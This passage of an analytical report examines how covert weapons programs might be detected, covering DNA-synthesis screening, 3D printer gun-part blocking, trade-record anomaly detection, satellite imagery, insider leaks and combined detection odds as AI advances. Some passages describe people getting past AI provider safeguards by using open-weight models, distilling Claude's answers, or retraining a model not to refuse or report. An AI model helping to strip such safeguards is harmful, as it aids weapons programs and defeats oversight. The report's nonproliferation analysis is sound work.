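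One encouraging aspect is that researchers found a gap and helped companies close most of it before anyone was known to have exploited it. Members of the chemical weapons treaty took 27 years to close a similar gap for Novichok agents.

But the updated software still starts from proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which new proteins would be dangerous is a significant future challenge. A protein with no close relative on the list creates the same difficulty as an unlisted chemical.

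Many gene-synthesis companies do more than the law requires. Like everyone else, they must follow US rules that restrict who may possess certain dangerous genetic material and require a license to export some genes. But at the start of 2026, no US federal law required them to screen their orders. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal funding were supposed to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty, which would still need the approval of the European Parliament and member states.

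Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage because it costs money and delays orders. It also lets a customer refused by one company try another. The Wittmann study's recommendations, as summarized by the DNA manufacturer IDT, include sharing information among synthesis companies, researchers and biosecurity experts.

### 3D printers that block gun parts

In 2026, several US states considered an even more direct check, inside the machine that makes the part. New York was the first to enact one, in May, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. California followed in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047, according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to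 state-approved models* (2026) reported that the bill was similar to one that legislators had proposed in Washington State.

The laws rely on shape recognition. According to Fortune (2026), software would compare each file with a digital library of firearm parts and reject files that are too similar. The printer would not start the job, so nobody might be alerted to the attempt.

Neither state's requirement has taken effect. As of May, California's bill required the state to publish performance standards for the software by January 2028, according to 3D Printing Industry. The California Senate's analysis for legislators, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, says manufacturers would have until March 2029 to attest that each model they want to sell there complies. The bill would also make it a crime to disable the software in order to make firearms. New York's requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest,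 and later if a group of experts finds that the technology is not yet feasible.

That provision suggests that nobody has shown that shape recognition works well enough for this purpose. A gun contains tubes, springs and brackets that resemble parts of many other machines. If the software rejects everything similar, it will block honest customers, and if it rejects only close matches, it will miss new designs. The software can check only the shape, whereas a screener at a DNA company can ask the customer what an order is for.

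The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the requirement impossible to implement and, in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), objects that it threatens privacy, free speech and consumer rights. A printer that checks every file has to examine many that have nothing to do with guns. The US Supreme Court has not settled whether a gun blueprint is more like protected speech or a gun part, a question raised in the Syracuse Law Review. Some of California's new gun laws will probably also face challenges under the constitutional right to bear arms, according to Zinshteyn (2026) in *Newsom signs new gun control laws*.

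Supporters point to the growth of homemade guns, which have no serial numbers. In 2017 police reported recovering about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes, and by 2023 the yearly figure was close to 27,500. Those figures include guns made without 3D printers, and the Justice Department did not say how many were 3D-printed.

Even if the technology works, it would do little to expose a covert program, because the library will contain gun parts, not centrifuge or missile components. Governments could add such components, but they would have to give manufacturers around the world a collection of sensitive shapes.

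### Work that no outside company sees

All these checks depend on the customer using a service or machine that someone else controls. Someone who uses an open-weight model needs neither. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest models available to the public. A covert program that lasts three years could therefore gain most of the abilities that providers guard today without opening an account.

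Several people Anthropic investigated already had their own models. A Chinese defense researcher used Claude to build software for targeting air defenses and connected the software to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished system, which ran on local models.

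Anthropic also accuses several Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. It warns that these models can gain dangerous abilities but do not have Claude's safeguards. If that is right, strict checks on one model may delay the spread of its abilities by less than Anthropic hopes.

Outsiders can lose sight of physical equipment in the same way. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer does not have to send its sequences to a supplier, and a company with its own robots does not need a cloud laboratory. Buying the equipment leaves a record, but thousands of honest laboratories buy the same machines.

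| Company | What it might see of the hidden line | Innocent explanation | When it would see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Questions about making or handling a toxic chemical | Safety work on farm products | The chemists use an open-weight model |
| Cloud laboratory | Small test batches and their results | Development of a new coating | The company uses its own laboratory |
| DNA company | An order, if the weapon involves a protein | Enzyme research | The weapon is an ordinary chemical |
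| Printer maker | The shape of a part, if software checks it | Spare parts for pumps | The library contains only gun parts |

Innocent explanations are hard to dismiss because most people who give them are telling the truth. Makers of farm chemicals have to study how toxic their products are. Defense laboratories study nerve agents to build detectors and treat victims. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Reporting every such project would overwhelm the authorities with false alarms, but a provider that waited for clear proof might never report anything.

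### States and small groups

Most of the people in Anthropic's 11 published cases had ties to a government, its armed forces or a state research program. This is weak evidence that AI providers are best at catching states, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and had blocked many of the countries involved. Users in those countries were breaking the rules by using the service at all. A government in a country that the company serves could attract much less attention.

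Catching a state's researchers also may not stop them, because the state can replace a banned account, use another company's model or run its own. It can buy a DNA synthesizer and print parts on machines it has modified. It might still use American AI models because they are better, as the virologists in the chikungunya case did. If it does, the provider's main contribution is intelligence. The Moscow procurement manager's briefings would have been useful to a European licensing office whether or not Anthropic banned the account, but only if the office received the information.

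Small groups are easier to stop than governments. They have fewer experts, so they depend more on a good model's help. They are less likely to own a laboratory or a DNA synthesizer, and they cannot order the police to ignore a report. A refused order may delay them by months or end the project. The checks therefore probably do more to prevent a crude attack by a few people than to expose a government's program. Open-weight models weaken the checks on small groups as well, although a group that gets its design from one still needs ingredients, equipment or DNA.

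The coatings company falls between the two. It has its own chemists, reactors and computers, so it can avoid most outside services, but its managers may use a commercial AI model because their staff already use it for their other work. People with much more to hide have described their plans to Claude because it was convenient. If the managers did the same, any alarm would go to the AI company, which would know nothing about the plant's purchases and would have to decide whether to report a question about a toxic chemical to the authorities.

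## Searching trade records and imagery for anomalies

An AI provider may notice a customer's suspicious questions and a supplier may notice its odd orders, but neither can see the other's evidence. Analysts looking for undeclared programs try to combine such evidence using shipping records, company registers and satellite images. Anyone can buy many of these, so analysts need neither inspection rights nor the suspect's cooperation. But they have to search the records of a great many companies, most of them honest.

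### A trial on 4.3 million trade records

*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the best-documented attempt to find hidden weapons buyers this way. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that analyzes security data, ran the two-year project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

The analysts worked with bills of lading, which list a cargo's contents, sender and recipient. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers. Earlier researchers had mostly used national trade statistics, which might show that a country had imported more lathes but not which company had bought them.

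The analysts searched by trading partner because searching by product did not work well. One customs code can cover both a controlled machine and many ordinary ones. For Pakistan, they started with 55 organizations that American and Japanese authorities had linked to its nuclear program. They identified the foreign companies that supplied those 55, then looked for other Pakistani customers of the same suppliers. This produced 3,080 new "entities of concern," which the analysts ranked by risk. During the research, the US Commerce Department added at least six of the companies they had rated particularly risky to its Entity List.

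A second problem was that the same company may appear in trade records under several spellings and abbreviations. The team trained a program to recognize known buyers from other details, such as their addresses, goods and trading partners. The program flagged 12,000 more shipments, about doubling the total, and saved 200 hours of work. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments it flagged 46, and analysts judged two of those to be false alarms.

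That program was good at recognizing companies already under suspicion but poor at finding new ones, so the team used an autoencoder for that task. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a short summary and then rebuilds the record from it. Because the summary is too short to hold every detail, the network learns what records usually look like and rebuilds unfamiliar ones much less accurately than typical ones.

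A common way to score the difference is to add up the squared errors:

score = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …

Here the x values describe the real shipment and the y values the rebuilt one. Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each shipment. If the network rebuilds (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) as (0.2, 0.4, 0.9), the score is 0.01. If it rebuilds (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) as (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), the score is 0.45, and an analyst should probably examine the shipment.

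The team trained the autoencoder on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to a country's weapons program. They then ran it on all 4.3 million rows and picked out unknown companies whose scores resembled those of the known high-risk ones. This gave them 50 new leads for experts to review.

One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a laboratory and enrichment site linked to a nuclear weapons program. It had received lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring devices, but the analysts found no evidence of its business online or in company registers. The search by trading partner had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known buyers. During the project, the Commerce Department acted against two of its foreign suppliers, but the shipping records were too vague to show whether any of the goods were of a controlled type.

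| Method | What it looked for | What it flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | New buyers in Pakistan | 3,080 entities | US listed at least 6 |
| Matching on other details | Known buyers under other spellings | 46 of 6,179 shipments in one batch | Analysts rejected 2 |
| Autoencoder | New buyers with unusual trade | 50 leads from 4.3 million rows | US listed at least 4 |

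The four listings are encouraging but limited evidence that the screening works. Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) reported that the screening led to the listings, whereas Arterburn and colleagues say only that they happened during the project. The government may already have been investigating the same companies. A listing also does not prove a violation, because the Entity List is a list of suspects.

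Four listings from 50 leads is 8 percent, but the true share of weapons buyers could be higher because the government may not have listed every guilty company. Nobody knows how many buyers the autoencoder missed. It may have learned to treat some of them as normal, since its training data included any covert buyer that nobody suspected.

### What has come into use since

Other researchers have built similar tools to detect other crimes. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (2022), for example, proposes software to pick out suspicious US timber imports for closer checks. According to Allison and Herzog, national intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping data. Agencies seldom publish their results, so outsiders cannot tell how well this works.

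The IAEA is more open about its methods. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says the agency now uses machine learning to collect and process the outside information it checks declarations against, and has expanded its continuous monitoring alerts. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes software that filters open sources for relevance and detects changes between satellite images.

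Experts from member states helped the agency define a model of an undeclared nuclear facility so that analysts could work backwards from a weapon to the traces of making it. The model includes the equipment, industry and knowledge a state would need to build such a facility, and the time needed to process enough material for a bomb.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, concluded that AI was already helping to sort open sources and review camera footage, but could not replace analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) described two new projects, one to find uses for AI and the other to combine the agency's scattered data on one platform. The agency therefore uses parts of the approach that C4ADS tested, but is still working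 on linking its records.

### What a satellite can see

The IAEA bought 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023 (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, 2024). It acquired more than 2,800 in 2025 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). Commercial satellites now photograph many places daily, so a sponsor has less time to build or move something between pictures.

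Analysts compare images of the same place at different times to look for new buildings, excavation, fences, guard posts and changes in traffic. Vapor from cooling towers or warm water entering a river can show that a plant is running and help analysts estimate how much nuclear material it uses or produces. Radar satellites can take images at night and through clouds.

Allison and Herzog point out that satellites that measure heat can reveal activity at reactors or enrichment plants. In January 2026, however, the IAEA still listed analyzing thermal images among the abilities for which it most needed outside support.

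In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan linked to its enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The images gave inspectors a good reason to ask for access, but they could not show what was in the vehicles or how much uranium was in the tunnels. Inspectors had been unable to verify the uranium for nearly a year, according to a text for the agency's Board of Governors (IAEA, 2026).

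A small plant on an industrial estate is much harder to find than a large isolated site, because fences, trucks, chimneys and warm roofs are normal on an estate. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to have trouble telling even a data center from other industrial buildings, although its cooling equipment may help identify it. The coatings company's hidden line produces 0.1 percent of the plant's output inside an existing building, so it needs no new fence and hardly any extra deliveries.

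Thermal imagery would not reveal the workshop either. Suppose a thermal sensor measures the average temperature of squares 100 meters across. A workshop 20 meters by 20 meters fills 4 percent of a square. If its roof is 10 degrees warmer than everything around it, the average rises by only about 0.4 degrees. A sharper sensor could pick out the workshop, but ordinary coating work would also explain a warm roof.

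Software can compare far more images than people can, but it needs labeled examples to learn from. Parada and colleagues note that images of weapons-related sites are scarce and that labeling them takes experts a long time. Software trained on images of large nuclear sites would also be of little use to analysts assessing a converted chemical workshop.

### Owners, addresses and ships

Trade records can lead analysts to a front company that hides the real buyer. Company registers may then show who owns and runs it, where it is based and how old it is. A three-month-old company that imports precision machine tools and shares a director with a sanctioned firm deserves a closer look. Property records, official gazettes and public tenders can add further details.

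Analysts can also link shipments through the ships that carried them. In one case, the C4ADS team noticed that a single vessel had carried several flagged shipments. The team examined the rest of its cargo and found that it had also delivered to several organizations that the analysts thought likely to supply the country's weapons program. The team circulated its findings within two days of the flagged shipments' arrival, whereas governments took years to expose the Toshiba and Rabta sales. A warning that early could let officials question the next shipment before it leaves.

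The quality of these sources varies greatly by country. Some registers do not name a company's real owners, and others are expensive or hard to search. Many honest small companies share an address because they use the same accountant or registration agent. Arterburn and colleagues suggested adding data on ships' owners and voyages, partly because such data may be harder to manipulate than trade records.

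Registers are most useful for finding companies with no real business. The coatings company's register entry could be completely accurate, and its bills of lading could look as ordinary as its license applications.

### Why most alarms are false

Covert programs are rare, so even a good test will mostly flag honest companies. Suppose that five of 5,000 chemical plants belong to a covert program. A test catches 90 percent of the covert plants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It can be expected to produce

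5 × 0.90 = 4.5 correct flags and

4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250 false alarms.

Only 4.5 of about 254 flags, or 1.8 percent, are right. An official who treated each flag as proof would wrongly accuse about 55 companies for every guilty one.

The flags can still be very useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Inspectors who visited the 254 flagged plants would expect to reach 4.5 of the five covert ones, whereas 254 random visits would have about a one-in-four chance of reaching any. At the OPCW's 2024 pace of 137 visits a year to plants like the coatings company's, visiting all the flagged plants would take almost two years. If inspectors had only a 20 percent chance of noticing weapons work at each covert plant they visited, they would find about one.

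A second test helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, meaning that an honest plant flagged by one is no more likely than any other honest plant to fail the other. With the same error rates for each test, the results would be:

| Independent tests that flag the plant | Covert plants left | Honest plants left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
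| Two | 4.1 | 12 | 24% |
| Three | 3.6 | 0.6 | 85% |

The price is that more covert plants escape. When analysts insist on three flags, they lose more than one of the five.

Tests that use the same data are rarely independent. If a coatings plant makes one strange but innocent purchase, two programs that read the same shipping records may both flag it. Suppose the second program flags all 4.5 covert plants that the first one flagged, but also half of the 250 honest ones. The share of correct flags then rises to only 3.5 percent, instead of the 24 percent expected from independent tests.

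In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) screened 100,000 trade records and selected 1,288 for customs review, mainly because of odd prices per kilogram. He then trained a second model to predict the risk scores from the first stage and used it to check which features marked a risky shipment. It identified vague descriptions and high values. Because the second model was trained on the first stage's scores, their agreement shows only that the scoring was consistent, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the 1,288 shipments were illegal.

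Anomalies in different kinds of data can have the same innocent cause. A company that is expanding buys unusual equipment and puts up a new building, so it may look suspicious in both trade records and satellite images. A chemical sample from inside the plant is a better second test because an ordinary expansion would not leave traces of a weapon. Nuclear inspectors use particle samples for this purpose.

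Analysts can also raise the share of flags that are right by starting with a smaller group. If only 500 of the 5,000 plants could use a certain scarce ingredient, and all five covert plants are among them, the first test produces 25 false alarms instead of 250, and about 15 percent of its flags are right. Lee, Lim and Yim found in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* that trade data can help predict a country's proliferation risk. Narrowing the group depends on knowing how a program would work. If AI finds a route that avoids the ingredient, the covert plant may be among the 4,500 that analysts set aside.

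### Can AI give the searchers the advantage?

AI helps most with the volume of material. No team of people could read 800 million shipping records, but software can standardize their formats, match company names across alphabets and connect a buyer to its directors and ships. A language model can also read local news, court papers and technical articles in many languages. At a 2021 workshop of US national laboratories, researchers presented a method that used keywords in several languages to find where nuclear expertise was developing.

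AI could also make false alarms faster to check. Physics Today reported that investigating the Pakistani companies could take other analysts from hours to years. If each of 250 false alarms took two working days, clearing them would take one analyst about two years. If AI cut that to two hours each, the job would take about three months. However, an AI system that reads only the original trade records is not an independent test, so it may repeat the original mistake.

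A harder problem is that analysts have very few confirmed covert weapons programs to learn from, perhaps only a handful, most of them old. Customs services have a milder form of this problem. *GraphFC* (2023), a study of customs fraud, starts from the fact that officers inspect only a small share of shipments, so they do not know whether most of the others were declared honestly.

Nobody can say with confidence that a test catches 90 percent of covert plants. A test with a true success rate of 55 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all five known examples. Those examples may also be easier to detect than the rest, because someone managed to find them.

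*Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021), the record of the laboratories' meeting, warns that relying on data without expert knowledge "will lead to spectacular failures in the wild." It proposes building specialists' knowledge into the software. That helps with familiar weapons, but specialists may know little about a new chemical or process that AI has just invented.

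The data can also lack necessary detail. *Machine Learning Applications in Nonproliferation* (Withorne, 2020) describes software trained to recognize dual-use equipment in photographs. The software could identify the type of equipment but often not its size or material, which can determine whether a buyer needs a license. Better image recognition would not completely solve this, because two metals can look the same in a photograph.

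Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told Physics Today that buyers who know about the software could change their behavior to hide the patterns it detects. He also doubted that the study had shown the benefits to be worth the cost. Governments can restrict access to trade records. Parada and colleagues warn that states could also use AI to forge satellite images, to hide their own work or incriminate someone else. The IAEA checks information from outsiders before using it, and buying images from several companies makes a forgery harder to sustain.

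The Nuclear Threat Initiative's co-chair, Ernest Moniz, was more optimistic and saw "enormous deterrent value" in the method. He has a point, because a buyer that avoids every supplier with suspicious customers may have to pay more, wait longer or accept worse equipment. The deterrent is strongest for goods with few sellers, such as centrifuge parts, and much weaker for a drone maker that can buy motors from hundreds of shops.

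AI design could weaken the method by making unusual purchases unnecessary. An autoencoder gives high scores to shipments that look strange, so a program that uses common ingredients and ordinary machines will tend to score low, and better software cannot detect a difference that is not in the records. AI is therefore likely to help searchers most with nuclear programs and least with established chemical companies.

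A high anomaly score is a reason to look more closely at a company, not evidence that it has broken the law. It could justify questioning a supplier, inspecting the company or delaying an export license. A government would want more than a score before requesting a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared chemical plant in another country.

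## Insiders, combined methods and the pace of AI

People who work in a building may know what goes on inside it, which analysts can only guess from trade data and satellite images. Insiders revealed the Toshiba sale and Novichok, and a defector gave Britain a detailed account of Biopreparat. Human sources are the "surest way" to find a secret store of nuclear weapons, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005).

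The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached this view partly because other methods work badly against a hidden stockpile. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons without visible guards, and radiation detectors work only within about 100 meters. But some people have to know what is inside, and a government can never be sure that they will all stay loyal.

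Nuclear inspectors rely on such sources indirectly. To find undeclared plants, the IAEA uses its own limited information and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failure of the IAEA's strongest inspection system, the one that includes the Additional Protocol. However, that system has faced at most a few known attempts to cheat, and any undetected violations would be missing from the record. If it caught three out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent, since a system with that rate would catch all three one time in 20.

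### How often intelligence gets it wrong

Two accounts of errors in nuclear intelligence seem to contradict each other. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied US assessments of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argued that existing policy often distorted the analysis. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study he published with Adam Mount in 2014, describes an uneven record of both overestimates and underestimates.

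Alex Bollfrass, a security researcher, compared American, British and German intelligence from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because Montgomery counted countries and Bollfrass counted estimates. One badly misjudged country could therefore affect Montgomery's result much more than Bollfrass's. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) falls between them. It covers close to 200 US assessments of countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and finds that almost 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy rose sharply during the period as analysts learned from early failures.

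None of these figures measures the share of covert programs that intelligence agencies find. If eight of 100 estimates concerned a country with a hidden program, an agency that missed all eight but was right about the other 92 would score 92 percent. No comparable count exists for chemical or biological weapons, and the governments that named suspected biological sites in Iraq were wrong about all of them.

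Bollfrass also found that assessments were less accurate for programs that imported a lot, even though imports should leave a trail. Intelligence tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, perhaps because inspectors at open sites make secret work harder to hide.

### Why insiders talk or stay silent

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have much to gain and little to lose by revealing it. People in weapons programs usually have a lot to lose. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison after describing Israel's undeclared nuclear work to a British newspaper in 1986.

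Governments can make insiders more willing to report by offering money and legal protection. The US Treasury rewards people who report money laundering or sanctions violations. If the penalties exceed $1 million, an informant can receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive offers no reward, but it bans retaliation and requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up confidential reporting channels. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, which could include a model that helps users make weapons.

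These laws work best when a company is breaking the rules of a government that wants to know about it. A chemist at the coatings company could use them if the managers were acting alone. If the government had ordered the work, the chemist would be reporting the program to its sponsor. Rewards based on fines also don't help when nobody can fine the offender.

The National Academies discuss an international alternative called "societal verification." Each state would make it a crime to take part in banned weapons work, require people to report violations to an international commission, and guarantee immunity to those who report. The chemical weapons treaty already requires states to criminalize banned work, but it gives workers no protected way to report violations to the OPCW.

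*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests further measures for a treaty on AI. Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder to silence them. In a chemical plant, a worker might then notice that a product was missing from the declaration. But the coatings company's declaration is so brief that its workers would have little to compare with what they see. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well either method would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are or how well they lie.

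### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group could keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret, that each has a chance p of leaking it in any year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak in t years is then about

1 − e^(−Npt).

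Grimes used a p of about 4 in a million. With 30,000 people, the chance of exposure over ten years is about 71 percent. With 50 people it is about 0.2 percent. (The formula as Grimes printed it gives 68 percent for the larger group, because it uses the yearly chance of at least one leak instead of the expected number of leaks. The difference disappears for small groups.)

The value of p is the weak point because Grimes calculated it from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

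| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest value to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. With the FBI value, which is 60 times higher, 50 people would have a 12 percent chance of exposure over ten years instead of 0.2 percent. He also counted whole agencies as conspirators, although most of their staff probably knew nothing. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, its leak rate would be 100 times higher than he estimated.

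Studying only secrets that failed creates a bias in the other direction. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* points out that nobody knows how many succeed, and calls Grimes's study "seriously flawed in multiple ways." A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) described Grimes's input values as "completely unsupportable." Grimes reused the same p in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), so that study is not a second test of it.

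If 30,000 Biopreparat employees had known about the weapons work, Grimes's lowest p would predict a first leak after about eight years on average, and the FBI value would predict one within two months. Pasechnik defected after about 15 years. The comparison is crude because many employees did not know, but it suggests that p depends heavily on what happens to people who talk.

Grimes also assumes that a single leak ends the secret, but in practice somebody has to believe the leak. The FBI's whistleblower wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public, and Japan rejected the first accusations against Toshiba. The model therefore can't be used to calculate the odds that a particular program will come to light, but it can still show how those odds change with the number of people involved.

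### When AI replaces staff

Replacing some of a program's staff with AI also removes potential informants. Suppose a state program employs 1,000 people who know its purpose, and each has the leak rate from the FBI case. The chance of a leak within ten years is 91 percent. If AI lets the program manage with 100 people, the chance falls to 22 percent. If those 100 also finish in five years, it falls to 12 percent.

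The real drop could be larger, because a sponsor who needs only 100 people can choose the most loyal and watch them more closely. But each of them would know more, so a defector could reveal more than a specialist in a large organization could.

Detection also depends on which people AI replaces. At the coatings company, somebody still has to run the reactors, move the drums and deal with the waste. These workers see physical evidence, but they may believe they are making an ordinary product. The development chemists would know it wasn't, but their jobs are the easiest for AI to take over. AI could therefore replace the few witnesses who would understand what they were seeing, even if most of the others remained.

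Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers," models trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart thought that, with a few years of research, it was probably feasible to train the systems of 2024 to refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. A covert program could take an open-weight model and train it not to refuse or report. Baker and colleagues reply that this would require people, who might talk. But a small technical team could probably do it, so it would add few potential informants.

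### How methods combine

Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If they work independently and have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of detecting a program, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose the coatings company's program lasts ten years, 50 people know about it and it places 30 licensed orders abroad. Routine inspections had about a 6 percent chance of catching such a program, and end-use checks had 21 percent. The FBI leak rate gives 12 percent for insiders, and 10 percent is a guess for trade data. Together they give

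1 − 0.94 × 0.79 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 41 percent.

Suppose AI cuts the licensed orders to three and the number of people who know about the program to ten, and makes the purchases look more ordinary. The four methods' chances of detecting the program might then become 6, 2, 2 and 3 percent, which combine to only 12 percent. The methods weaken together because they all depend on the program needing outside goods and people.

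The formula fails when methods share a blind spot. Four independent methods that each catch 30 percent of programs would together catch 76 percent. Suppose instead that half of all programs use unlisted, locally bought ingredients in a working plant, which none of the four methods can detect, and that each method independently catches 60 percent of the rest. Each method would still catch 30 percent overall, but together they would catch only 49 percent. Adding more methods with the same blind spot could never raise the total above 50 percent.

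Baker and colleagues describe their six ways of verifying an AI treaty as "largely independent." The claim is more believable for a sensor and a whistleblower than for two methods that rely on the same company's records. Even when sources are different, analysts can misread all of them if they share a wrong assumption. Before 1991, Western analysts expected Iraq to use newer enrichment methods, and that expectation could mislead someone reading a purchase order as easily as someone looking at a photograph.

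Combining methods also adds false alarms. If each of the four methods wrongly flags 5 percent of honest plants, and inspectors respond to any single flag, they will suspect nearly a fifth of all honest plants.

Methods can also help one another in ways the formula leaves out. When South Africa disclosed its former nuclear weapons program in 1993, it gave the IAEA a history of the program and a list of people who had worked on it. Inspectors interviewed them and used the enrichment plant's old records to recalculate its daily production. The records implied that the plant's waste contained much more uranium-235 than the official accounts showed, and measurements of the waste confirmed this. The inspectors narrowed the uncertainty to less than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 percent of the declared stock. No single method would have been as convincing, but combining them depended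 on South Africa cooperating and having kept its records.

Insiders can also tell inspectors where to look when a country does not cooperate. Gary Samore, a former US official, said that negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal felt confident it would cover all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA had such a thorough picture of the program. Hvylya's *CIA Defectors Enable Stuxnet, the Iran Deal and the 2025 Air Strikes* reports this secondhand, from a New Yorker report about the agency's Iranian recruits. The picture may still have been incomplete, since the recruits could describe only what they knew.

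### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a model of how AI might change the odds of hiding a nuclear program. They offer it as a way to organize the argument, not as a forecast. It gives the ability to hide a program a score that starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve:

concealment = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)).

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate. The score cannot pass 120, because even a perfect design does not remove the need for material and plants. The model has three versions of AI progress, in which concealment at first grows at a rate that would double it every three years, every 25 months or every seven months.

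Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it after a crisis. It reaches 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7. With heavy investment, it instead reaches 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3 and 82 in year 6.

The difference between the two scores determines the chance of detecting an attempt. If "lead" means concealment minus detection, then

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × lead)).

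The article also prints a simpler version with the sign reversed, which would make better-hidden programs easier to find. In the correct version, the chance of detection is 55 percent when the scores are equal, about 98 percent when detection leads by ten points, and 12 percent when concealment does. The change is even steeper with heavy investment, because 0.6 replaces 0.4.

The model's last assumption is that states begin 0.05 covert attempts a year, or one every 20 years. The model then adds up the attempts expected to escape detection over ten years.

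| Concealment growth | Investment in detection | Concealment overtakes detection | Years left × 0.045 | Allison and Herzog's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Normal | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | Normal | Year 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fast | Normal | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow | Heavy | Not within ten years | 0 | 0.00 |
| Medium | Heavy | Year 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast | Heavy | Year 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

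The fourth column almost reproduces the results with a single multiplication. The detection curve is so steep that the model catches nearly every attempt until concealment overtakes detection, and misses about 90 percent afterwards. At 0.05 attempts a year, that means 0.045 missed attempts a year, so each result is roughly 0.045 times the number of years left after concealment overtakes detection.

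The assumed growth rates determine when the two scores cross. Allison and Herzog based these rates on the spread of 3D printing, the progress of computer chips and the pace of AI development, none of which measures how well a state can hide an enrichment plant. The starting scores of 20 and 50 reflect a general view that detection is ahead today, but nobody has measured that gap either.

The model's ten-year limit also makes heavy investment look more effective than it is. In the slow scenario, concealment overtakes detection about four months after the model stops. If the model ran for 15 years without further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21 instead of zero. In the fast scenario, the extra investment delays the point at which concealment overtakes detection by only about four months.

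### What the model can support

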